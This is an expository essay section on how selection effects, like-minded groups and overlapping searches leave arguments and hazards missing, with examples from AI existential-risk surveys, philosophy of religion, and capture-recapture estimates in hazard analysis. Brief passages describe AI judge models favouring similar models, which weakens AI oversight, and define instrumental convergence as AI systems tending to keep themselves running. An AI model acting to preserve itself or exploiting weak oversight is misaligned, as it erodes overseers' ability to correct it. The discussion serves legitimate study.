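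AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and didn't analyse it carefully or check it for errors. If those who changed their answers were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur in about one in 80 polls. For a split of 100 to 75 (20% and 15% of 500 people), it would be about one in 14. The versions with and without counterarguments also ran in different rounds, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed. People also changed their estimates more often when answering with a slider, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice, and gave much lower estimates when answering with buttons, which included options for less than 1% and for 1–5%.

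Estimates of existential risk from AI rose after a public talk in March 2026, even though the audience heard counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people at Harvard University taken before and after the event. Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions afterward. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

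The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median simply moved into the next one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How much people changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised | Lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
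| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what one would expect if newcomers were hearing most of the arguments for the first time. The experts' fall is based on only two people, so it is weak evidence that expertise reverses the effect.

The results may differ because Soares could answer each objection on the spot, while the poll's counterarguments went unanswered. A reader of the AI Impacts post had proposed following each counterargument with a response, but admitted that this might just reverse the effect again. The two studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, started with much higher estimates, listened for an hour, and answered a question that assumed AI companies would proceed largely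 unimpeded. There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The speaker and the moderator also ran the study.

Attendees also became more confident, by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale and by 0.8 among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs. The link could also arise if attendees treated the arguments they had heard as nearly all there were, much as the students did with the cut tree. Neither survey asked people how many of the relevant arguments they thought they had heard, so we can't tell how far the newcomers allowed for arguments they hadn't heard.

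## Communities whose members think alike

People can fill gaps in their own lists by asking others, but friends and colleagues tend to know the same arguments. Discussing a question with them can make everyone more confident without adding many new arguments. The people who know a debate best may also be those who favored a particular conclusion from the start.

### What a group talks about

*Group polarisation* is the tendency of a group to end a discussion with a more extreme version of the view most members already held. In the 1970s the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained it with persuasive arguments theory. A group's *argument pool* is all the arguments its members could bring to a discussion, and each member starts out knowing only some of them. If most of the pool favours one side, most of what members learn from each other will favour that side too.

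Suppose there are sixteen equally good arguments about closing a street, eight for and eight against. The pool of arguments available to the residents contains all eight in favour but only two against. Each of six residents starts with three arguments picked at random from this pool, so on average each knows 2.4 in favour and 0.6 against. After they share everything they know, each knows about 7.1 in favour and 1.8 against, and the average lead for closure grows from 1.8 arguments to 5.3. The residents are right to be more confident given what they have heard, but they never heard the six objections missing from their pool.

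A rival explanation is that people change their positions to match or outdo the rest of the group. Burnstein and Vinokur tested this in 1975 by telling people what others had chosen. People changed their own choices if they then had time to think about the question, but not if they had to write about a different one. This suggests that other people's views matter largely because they prompt people to look for the reasons behind them. In a 1986 review, Daniel Isenberg found support for both explanations, with an average correlation of about 0.75 for arguments and 0.44 for comparison with others.

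Polarisation doesn't prove that a group is wrong. If a claim is true, a complete pool of arguments may well mostly support it, and people who share those arguments with each other should become more confident.

Groups also fail to pool everything their members know. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, a type of task that Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Such a task has a best answer, but each member's own information usually points to a worse one (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021, *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*). The group can find the best answer only by combining facts that different members hold.

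For example, suppose three inspectors all know the same four reasons to keep a bridge open, and each also knows two reasons to close it that the others don't. Each inspector knows more reasons to keep it open than to close it, but together they know six reasons to close it and only four to keep it open. If each inspector has a 50% chance of mentioning any reason they know, a reason that all three know will come up 87.5% of the time, because any of them can raise it, while a reason that only one knows will come up 50% of the time. The average discussion will therefore include 3.5 reasons to keep the bridge open and 3 to close it, even though nobody is biased.

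Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies, spanning 25 years, of hidden profiles, tasks in which group members must pool what they know to find the best answer. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that all members had than of the facts that only some had, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. The quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with the share of its unshared facts that were mentioned at all, but only at 0.25 with the share of the discussion that was about them. Mentioning each fact once may matter more than discussing it at length, but these are only correlations, and better groups may both mention more facts and make better decisions.

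Differences in what members wanted do not fully explain why the groups failed. In the original experiment, up to a third of participants didn't prefer the candidate that their information was meant to favour. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes therefore gave each characteristic a numerical rating and paid people for choosing the best candidate. Preferences became much more uniform, but groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

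Sharing every fact wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people give more weight to facts that fit their first preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of groups would still fail for this reason. They also describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 40% of groups that exchanged facts before preferences found the best answer, compared with 7% of groups that stated their preferences first. A group compiling a list of risks could copy this by collecting reasons from each member before anyone gives a verdict.

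Making the group bigger has mixed effects. Tausczik and Huang ran a hidden profile task in online discussions of 4 to 32 people. Larger groups tended to share more facts, but people in medium-sized groups performed best.

Real groups may do better than these experiments suggest. Experimenters distribute the facts so that the shared ones mislead. In ordinary life, the unshared facts may often support the same conclusion as the shared ones, in which case leaving them out does less harm.

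### Who stays to hear all the arguments

So far the group's membership has been treated as fixed, but people choose which debates to join and when to leave. Dutilh Novaes (2023) notes in *Can arguments change minds?* that much evidence suggests arguments are not very efficient at changing minds. She argues that their effect depends on their quality and on other factors, including how messages spread through networks of attention. Someone who has heard every argument for an unusual claim has probably stayed interested for a long time, and people who stay interested are not a random sample of those who encounter it.

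The economist Philip Trammell worked out what follows from this in his essay "But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?" He imagines people who come across an unusual claim, such as that a particular religion is true, and listen to a first round of arguments for it. How compelling each person finds the arguments depends on the arguments' real strength plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. People who are not convinced enough lose interest and leave. The others explain their remaining doubts, an advocate answers with a second round, and the process repeats.

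Suppose 1,000 people start, the case has five steps, and each step convinces 80% of those who hear it:

| Step | People who hear it | People who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 |

Of the 410 people who heard the whole case, 80% believe it. If all 1,000 had heard it to the end and accepted each step at the same rate, only 33% would have accepted every step.

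Believers in this situation feel very secure. They know that most people who have studied the arguments agree with them, and that any particular sceptic got stuck at a step which most people who heard it found convincing. Both observations are correct, but they would be correct even if the claim were false.

The people who left are therefore worth asking. Suppose a case has five steps, and listeners leave at the first one that doesn't convince them. Each step would convince 90% of listeners if the claim were true and 80% if it were false. Among people who stayed for the last step, 90% would believe a true claim and 80% a false one, so the belief of any one of them would support the claim with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If everyone had to hear all five steps, 59% would believe a true claim and 33% a false one, a ratio of 1.8.

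The model works best for a long chain of reasoning in which every step is necessary. Someone who rejects one of several independent arguments has less reason to leave, since the others might still be good. If, as the model assumes, believers are only people whose random errors favoured the claim, one more sound objection should persuade many of them to leave. Committed believers in unusual claims often seem much harder to persuade than that, so something else, such as a shared bias, is probably involved as well. This doesn't undermine Trammell's argument, which only needs to show that a lopsided consensus can arise without such a bias.

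### Sempere's argument about AI risk

Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, applied this reasoning to AI in 2023. Sempere belongs to a forecasting group called Samotsvety, and he quotes an informal discussion among its members. He put the probability of catastrophe at about 10% and was criticising much higher estimates, such as 80% by 2070. His argument about selection has roughly four parts:

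1. *One side has searched harder.* A small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous. No community has put the same effort into finding arguments against.
2. *Sceptics leave.* Someone who hears the case and thinks the risk is below one in a million will probably go and work on something else. The forecasters mention neuroscientists, machine-learning engineers and policy specialists. Their objections may sound weak because nobody has spent years developing them.
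3. *The available arguments would therefore favour danger even if the danger were small.* One forecaster compares the situation to that of Christian apologists, Marxists and libertarians, who can all rebut the common objections to their views and sincerely feel they are winning.
4. *So a reader shouldn't become nearly certain because one side has the better arguments.* Sempere concludes that estimates of 70% or 80% are probably just incorrect. He had other reasons too, including distrust of long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts.

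Sempere also describes how debates with newcomers can mislead. He had seen advocates remark that each newcomer rejects the theory for a different reason, so advocates have to convince people one at a time. Suppose there are ten independent objections, each with a 10% chance of being both correct and fatal to the case. The advocates can expect to be right in nine out of ten conversations, but there is a 65% chance that at least one objection defeats the case.

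That calculation assumes that any single objection could defeat the whole case. Many advocates say that AI could cause a catastrophe in several separate ways, so an objection to one doesn't refute the others. Sempere thinks the case depends more on a series of steps that must all hold. People who disagree about this will also disagree about how much his argument from selection should lower their estimates.

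### Replies to Sempere

The main replies to Sempere's post came in its comments, from an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares's organisation. One was that we should also expect to see many arguments for a claim if it is true, because people accept and repeat arguments that are visibly correct. This challenges the third part of Sempere's argument, because the number of arguments on one side can't alone show that they are a biased selection. A critic also needs an account of how people found them, just as a reader needs search rates to correct a selected list. Without that account, a critic could call an organisation biased if it often argues that a danger exists, or unconvinced if it rarely does.

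The employee cited MIRI's history as evidence about the search. By this account, MIRI's founders had wanted to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but changed their minds after examining their assumption that it would go well. Their first big donor liked their optimism and stopped giving when they lost it. If the account is accurate, fear did not draw the founders to the subject. The account shows much less about people who joined later, when MIRI was already known for its warnings. Sempere replied that he wasn't alleging a conspiracy. Medieval theologians produced many proofs of God without one, and the problem can lie with a community even if each member is honest.

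Another reply was that people had argued about AI risk for decades and both sides had plenty of advocates. If so, selection would only mean that readers had to search a little longer for the missing arguments. This challenges the claim that one side has searched harder. The MIRI employee added that machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber people working on existential risk, and have financial and social reasons to say that their work is safe.

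The two sides may be talking about different kinds of effort. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that sceptical arguments had received extensive media coverage but hardly any rigorous academic treatment. So the sceptical case had plenty of advocates, as the reply claimed, but few people had developed it in detail, as Sempere claimed. However, Swoboda and colleagues didn't measure the gap with a systematic literature search.

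They tried to narrow the gap by setting out three popular arguments as explicit premises and testing them. One argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. They found no evidence for one of its premises, that such talk had increased investment in AI, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment. Even if the distraction argument is sound, it concerns what people should pay attention to and has little bearing on how likely extinction is. A list of popular sceptical arguments can therefore be fairly complete and still lack the ones relevant to that probability. One of the seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. This doesn't invalidate the analysis, but committed sceptics might have constructed stronger versions of the arguments.

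Sempere and the MIRI employee also disagreed about how much to conclude from selection effects. The employee objected that Sempere seemed to rule out anyone having enough evidence for a very high estimate. Selection effects can't justify ruling that out, since a few selected arguments may still be conclusive. Sempere agreed that experimental results, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still change his mind, but said he would discount weak or fuzzy arguments much more.

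### What a survey of AI experts can show

Whether sceptics leave early depends partly on what they have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. It is central to many arguments for existential risk from AI.

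Experts who knew less about such ideas tended to be less worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the relationship was often weak. For example, the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was only −0.23.

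Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, more than from rejecting its premises. Trammell's model predicts the same pattern because people who find the first arguments unconvincing stop reading and never learn the later ones. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

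A better test is to give arguments to people who didn't choose them. Field did this on a small scale, randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts, including a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show a clear effect. This is weak evidence against the arguments, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

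Stronger evidence would come from paying people with no prior position to study both sides for weeks, and recording the views of those who drop out. To test Sempere's claim about effort, a funder could pay able sceptics to develop their best case over several years. If that case remained weak, the imbalance he describes would matter less. One project, covered in the discussion of adversarial collaboration below, brought sceptics and worried people together to study their disagreement.

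### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy of religion is a useful test case because its specialists disagree sharply with other philosophers about theism, and researchers have asked them how they entered the field. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, 72.3% of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. Only 47 specialists took part, but *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) lists two later surveys with similar results. The figures were 73.1% and 23.9% in one, and 60.5% and 15% in the other.

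The specialists may know something the others don't. The blog post *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* puts the share of theists among specialists at 69.5% and argues that these specialists are the relevant experts because they have studied the arguments in the greatest depth. It concludes that the atheist majority among philosophers overall doesn't represent expert opinion. But if studying the arguments produced the theist majority, many specialists should have become theists after they began studying them.

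De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason, and 33% mentioned philosophical interest. Seventeen (12.2%) had gone from religious belief to nonbelief, often as undergraduates, while 13 (9.4%) had gone the other way. Conversion therefore doesn't explain the theist majority, most of whom were already theists when they entered the field.

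The survey does not show that studying the arguments favours atheism either. More people could lose their faith because more people started with one. The sample included 85 theists, and reversing the reported changes gives roughly 89 believers and 50 others at the start. On those figures, about 19% of the believers lost their belief and about 26% of the others became believers. These rates are rough because many people described complicated histories, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The survey also missed anyone who lost interest in the subject along with their faith.

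Besides selection, specialists' existing views may affect how they judge arguments. De Cruz reports that in earlier work with Johan De Smedt, atheists rated arguments against God's existence more highly than theists did, and another study found that theists responded more favourably to arguments for it. This may partly explain why specialists keep their original views. Even so, only 18% of those in De Cruz's survey reported little or no change in their religious views. Many others said their views had become better grounded or less extreme.

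De Cruz argues that learning about this self-selection doesn't by itself require philosophers to doubt their own views, since a religious background doesn't make someone bad at philosophy. She is more worried about the options the field has neglected. Her sample included 80 Christians but only four Jewish theists and one Muslim, and most published work compares Christian or generic theism with atheism. She imagines someone who argues carefully for one of three answers to a puzzle in a book, then finds that pages are missing and that there were thirty answers to choose from. That person should become less confident, even if she compared the three fairly.

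This seems right for an individual specialist, but an outsider who counts specialists has a different problem, because the theist majority among them mainly reflects who chose the subject. The atheist majority elsewhere consists largely of people who haven't studied it in depth. People who changed their minds after studying the arguments are better evidence than either majority, and in De Cruz's sample they changed in both directions.

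### Asking several language models

People now use language models to draft lists of arguments and risks, but answers from several models are less independent than they may seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three equally likely wrong answers, independent mistakes would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

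Listing arguments is more like open-ended writing than answering multiple-choice questions. Jiang and colleagues studied such writing by language models in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using a collection of 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. They found that a model often repeats itself when given the same request again, and that different models give strikingly similar answers.

Suppose each of five models has a 60% chance of listing a particular risk. If they search independently, all five will miss it only 1% of the time. If they share exactly the same blind spots, all five will miss it 40% of the time, and the other four add nothing to the first. Real models fall somewhere in between. These studies don't show where, because they tested models from 2025 or earlier and didn't measure how many risks all the models miss.

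Using one model to check another's list may not help much either. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Someone who wants a second opinion on a model's list would probably learn more from a person with different training and experience.

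## Estimating how many items are missing

A second person's list can fill gaps in the first, and comparing the two can suggest how many items both have missed. If two people search for hazards separately, the less their lists overlap, the more hazards probably remain to be found. A simple formula uses the overlap to estimate how many are missing, but the estimate can be badly wrong when the two people think alike.

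Biologists use the method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals that they can't catch all at once. Suppose they catch 60 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Once the fish have mixed, the biologists catch 70 and find that 28 are marked. Since 40% of the second catch is marked, the 60 marked fish are probably about 40% of all the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 150 fish.

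Lists of hazards work the same way. If one person lists 60 hazards, another lists 70, and 28 are on both lists, then

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 60 × 70 ÷ 28 = 150

Together the two people have found 60 + 70 − 28 = 102 hazards, so about 48 are missing.

This formula gives no answer if the lists share nothing, because it would divide by zero. It also tends to be unreliable when they share very little. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction that adds 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives 61 × 71 ÷ 29 − 1, or about 148. The correction matters more for short lists. For lists of six and seven hazards with one in common, the estimate falls from 42 to 27.

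When there are many lists, the Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the items found once and twice:

estimated number missing = (items found exactly once)² ÷ (2 × items found exactly twice)

Suppose ten people list hazards, and 40 hazards appear on only one list while 20 appear on exactly two. If many hazards turned up only once, people probably missed others by chance. The estimate is 40² ÷ (2 × 20), or about 40 missing hazards. A variant for small numbers of lists multiplies the result by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of lists. In the example with 60 and 70 hazards, this variant gives 49 missing, almost the same as the two-list formula.

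### When the estimate is too low

The two-list formula assumes that the searches are independent, that every item is equally easy to find, and that people can tell when two entries are the same item. Lists of hazards rarely meet these conditions. Suppose there are really 150 hazards, and two people each find 60 of them on average:

| How the two people search | Shared hazards | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
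| Each has a 40% chance of finding any hazard | 24 | 150 |
| Both find 70% of the mechanical hazards and 10% of the human ones | 37.5 | 96 |
| One finds 70% of the mechanical and 10% of the human ones, the other the reverse | 10.5 | 343 |

Half of the hazards are mechanical and half are human. Two mechanical engineers would get results like those in the second row. They would estimate that they had missed about 14 hazards, when they had missed about 68, nearly all of them human. Their lists would overlap so much because they know the same things. Lists from several language models with the same blind spots would lead to a similar underestimate.

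Hazards that neither person could ever think of don't affect the formula, so another 50 of them would leave every number in the table the same. For people with a common background, the estimate is therefore at best a lower bound, and the true total is probably higher. The third row shows that people with different backgrounds, such as an engineer and a psychologist, might overestimate the total because each looks where the other doesn't.

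### Tests with known defects

Nobody knows how many hazards a real system has, so researchers have tested the method on documents with a known number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) uses data from inspections by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight people had separately read each of eight documents describing what a program should do. The experimenters had put 15 to 29 defects, found in earlier work, back into each document. For each document, the researchers formed every possible team of two or more inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the true number.

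| What the method allows for | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences between inspectors or defects | −36% | −28% |
| Some inspectors are better than others | −45% | −34% |
| Some defects are harder to find than others | −52% | −28% |

With two inspectors, the method in the second row is the two-list formula, which would typically have given a total of 11 for a document with 20 defects. Two of Chao's estimators came closer on average but occasionally gave totals several times too high. Briand and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended the jackknife, the method in the last row.

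When estimates are usually too low, raising them all by a standard amount can bring the median error close to zero but make the estimates more scattered. Briand and colleagues found this when they used the typical error on seven documents to correct the estimates for the eighth. With two inspectors, the correction increased the variance of the jackknife's errors 3.7 times. Estimates that had been far too low were still too low, and fairly accurate ones became too high.

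Asking inspectors to estimate what share of the defects they have found may work better than the formula. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which these estimates had a median error of zero. This means only that about as many guesses were too high as too low, but the formula did worse. Inspectors who regularly check similar documents may have learned how much they usually miss, but people listing arguments about an unprecedented danger can't learn this.

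*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 conditions to see when the two-list formula fails. Every document had 30 defects. In the four conditions below, each inspector had a 45% chance of finding an easy defect and a 5% chance of finding a hard one.

| Hard defects, out of 30 | Share the pair found, on average | Median error of Chapman's version |
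|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | −3% |
| 10 | 50% | −33% |
| 20 | 30% | −57% |
| 30 | 10% | −85% |

In the last row, all the defects are equally hard to find, as the formula assumes, but the lists were so short that they usually had no defects in common, and the uncorrected formula produced no estimate in 924 of the 1,000 inspections. Across all 48 conditions, the median error of Chapman's version ranged from zero to −93%. This supports treating the estimate as a floor, at least when the same defects are hard for both inspectors to find, as they were throughout the simulation.

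A low estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger supposed that a company wants a second inspection whenever the first has found less than 57% of the defects. They compared decisions based on Chapman's version with never inspecting again. Using the estimate raised the share of correct decisions in 39 of the 48 conditions, by up to 62 percentage points. It lowered the share slightly in eight, where the pair had usually found enough defects already.

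But the estimate was right only 2% of the time in the condition where both inspectors were good at their job and two thirds of the defects were hard to find. The pair found 41% of the defects on average, but these were mostly the same easy ones, so the formula estimated that few remained. A manager who relied on the close agreement between the two lists would have stopped in almost every case where another search was needed.

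### Two workshops at a clinic

Researchers can measure how much searches for real hazards overlap, but they can't check the estimated total number of hazards. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues studied a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, each listed what could go wrong. One group spent two hours on a structured brainstorm, answering questions such as what would happen if the patient list didn't arrive. The other spent six hours going through each task, asking how it could fail and why. Both groups had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of the service's tasks.

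The brainstorm produced 61 risks and the longer method 72. On the brainstorm's list, 17 risks fully matched a risk on the other list and 11 partly matched one. On the longer method's list, 16 matched fully and 14 partly. Most of the risks on each list therefore had no match on the other. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and used Chapman's version to estimate that there were 190 risks in total, of which the two groups had found about 110.

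That total depends heavily on what counts as a match. "Unaware of patient transport needs" partly matches a failure to identify a patient's special requirements, for example, and two researchers who first judged the matches separately agreed only moderately. Recalculating the estimate with stricter and looser rules gives:

| A partial match counts as | Shared risks | Estimated total | Estimated number missing |
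|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 16.5 | 258 | 141 |
| Half a match | 22.75 | 190 | 80 |
| A full match | 29 | 150 | 46 |

(The numbers of shared risks are averages of the counts for the two lists, because one entry sometimes matched two on the other list.) The estimated number of missing risks triples between the rows, although the clinic is the same. Splitting and merging entries can change the estimate in the same way.

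The brainstorm missed more than minor risks. In the longer method, 12 of the risks marked for further analysis had the highest rating, including recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure the patient understood a new dose. The brainstorm's list fully matched none of the 12 and partly matched five. The brainstorm was much shorter, so this doesn't show that brainstorming itself is a worse method.

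Earlier interviews and analyses of incidents at the service had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but neither group listed much about it. The diagram both groups used covered only tasks under the service's control. Participants in the longer workshop discussed whether patients understood their treatment, then set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, even though the clinic takes blood samples. The formula couldn't account for these omissions because they came from a common starting point, so 190 is probably too low.

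### Other comparisons of hazard lists

The overlap between lists can increase without anybody finding more hazards. In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. One safety auditor matched the lists halfway through the assessment, and another matched them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results.

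| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with optional extras | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Midpoint, basic equipment | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

At the end, the formula gave an estimate of 47 hazards in total, only about one more than the contractors had found. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the search had matured, which is plausible because the ministry later abandoned the extras and the second contractor had added to its list. But 47 is fewer than the 56 hazards that the two lists already contained for the basic equipment at the midpoint. Some entries must have been dropped or merged, or the second auditor must have been more willing to count entries as matches. The low final estimate of missing hazards is therefore weak evidence that the lists were complete.

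The auditors faced some awkward choices in matching the two lists, because one contractor listed "human error" while the other had separate entries for stress, poor training and inadequate electronic manuals. The contractors also often disagreed about the severity of hazards they had both found. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but for two of the others, one contractor's rating was negligible and the other's was catastrophic. Differences in design explained some of the disagreement, since one contractor's equipment used more toxic materials.

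The contractors used checklists, past experience and HAZOP (a hazard and operability study), in which a team goes through a design part by part and uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to ask how each part could deviate from its intended behaviour. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports better results from pairs of equally expert HAZOP teams that analysed the same plant. Paired teams' findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If the teams' searches were independent, both would have missed about one major scenario in 400. But teams with similar training and the same method probably miss many of the same scenarios, so the real share could be much higher.

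Accidents are a harder test than a second team because they don't depend on what a team managed to imagine, though they don't reveal every hazard either. Caseley and colleagues describe experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In *Reducing unknown risk*, Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020) likewise describe a significant gap between the scenarios that companies foresee and those behind major accidents, and conclude that identifying hazards is never finished.

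### What later methods found at a chemical plant

A team can also look for omissions by using one method and then others of a different kind. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, did this while designing and starting up a Danish plant that handled poisonous, flammable methanol. They defined completeness both as the share of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds and as the share of the expected loss that those sources account for.

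The team began with HAZOP. Using a printed checklist of causes, the team recorded 19 disturbances in the parts that the new plant shared with an earlier design. It had recorded 9 in those parts when it analysed the earlier design without a checklist. The later analysis also took longer, and the plants weren't identical, but the checklist seemed to help most when people were tired and running out of ideas.

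Next, the team went through the operating instructions step by step, asking what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late, on the wrong object and so on. This led to 23 changes to the plant or its procedures. HAZOP had missed many of the problems because the operating instructions weren't available at the time and normal conditions in such a plant change from one step to the next. A third check, using a list drawn from about 2,000 accidents, took 20 minutes and revealed one more hazard.

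Starting up the plant exposed further problems. Someone opening a drain could be splashed with hot water, which the drawings weren't detailed enough to show. More seriously, a single electronic fault could open a valve at the bottom of the tank at any time and release boiling methanol. Someone had already recorded this as a general problem in the team's old notes, but the note was ambiguous and the changes that followed hadn't fully solved it. An item can therefore go missing after someone has found it, and comparing two finished lists won't reveal that.

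Sometimes a complete list already exists, so there is no need to estimate the total. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compares the safeguards named in 16 HAZOP studies of Indonesian oil and gas facilities with those on the facilities' engineering diagrams. Completeness varied significantly with the study leader's experience and the consistency of the method, and tended to improve when teams later revised their studies. This comparison measures how well teams recorded the alarms, valves and other protections already on the diagrams, so a team could list every one and still overlook a hazard that has no safeguard.

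For most lists, the nearest substitute for such a diagram is a pool of everyone's findings. Leidner (2015), in *Computer-Supported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks*, proposes combining several groups' lists, having judges review the entries, and measuring each group's list against the result, as researchers do when they test search engines. The measure is *recall*, the share of real items that a list caught. A pool overstates recall because it lacks the items that all the groups missed. In the example with 60 and 70 hazards, the first list has a recall of 59% against the pool of 102 but only 40% against the estimated total of 150.

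### Stopping when nothing new turns up

People who can't estimate a total often continue until new sources stop adding items, a point called *saturation*. An interviewer at the clinic might stop after several pharmacists in a row mention no new risk. Saturation uses the same kind of information as the Chao1 estimate. If every risk has come up several times, the Chao1 estimate of the number missing is zero.

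But saturation shows only that one search process has stopped finding new items. Suppose a clinic has 150 risks, of which pharmacists know about 100, and each pharmacist has a 20% chance of mentioning any one of those 100. After 20 interviews, the interviewer will have heard about 99 of the 100, and the next pharmacist will probably add nothing. The other 50 risks are still missing, and interviewing more pharmacists won't reveal them, though patients or family doctors might know about them.

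The first interview that adds nothing would be too early to stop, even for the risks pharmacists know. After 15 interviews, three or four of those 100 risks would typically still be missing, yet the next pharmacist would have about an even chance of mentioning nothing new. Running out of ideas by yourself is even weaker evidence that a list is complete, since Perkins's students gave many more arguments once an interviewer prompted them.

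### Using the estimates on arguments

All the tests and comparisons above involved hazards, safeguards or software defects. Capture-recapture has no comparable track record with arguments for and against a claim, so its accuracy there is unknown. The earlier model of biased searchers, with eight arguments for a false claim and twelve against it, suggests what could go wrong. Applying the two-list formula to the average lists gives:

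| Who searches | Length of the two lists | Shared arguments | Estimated total (truly 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two even-handed people | 10 and 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Two supporters of the claim | 9 and 9 | 5.25 | 15 |
| A supporter and an opponent | 9 and 11 | 3.75 | 26 |

The two supporters would estimate that they had missed two or three arguments, when they had actually missed about seven, nearly all of them objections. The formula would therefore most reassure people in a community that shares a view when their lists had the largest gaps.

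Estimating each side separately would help in this model. On average, the supporters each find six arguments for the claim, of which they share 4.5, and three against it, of which they share 0.75. The formula then correctly gives 8 arguments for and 12 against. But with so few objections on each list, there is a 46% chance that the lists share none, in which case the uncorrected formula gives no answer. More searchers would make this less likely. Real objections also differ in how easy they are to find, so the estimate for the neglected side would probably still be too low.

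Deciding whether two arguments are the same is at least as hard as matching hazards. If one person writes that closing a street would slow down ambulances and another writes that it would harm access, they may or may not be making the same argument. The safest approach is probably to have several people match the lists without knowing who wrote them, then report the estimate under both strict and loose matching rules.

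Even a correct total wouldn't show how much the missing arguments matter. For example, the council's list about the bridge left out only one consideration, the crack in the beam.

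## Systematic reviews of arguments and risks

The most direct way to identify missing arguments, rather than only estimate how many there are, is to read everything published on the question and write down every reason. That takes a great deal of work, but some researchers have done it.

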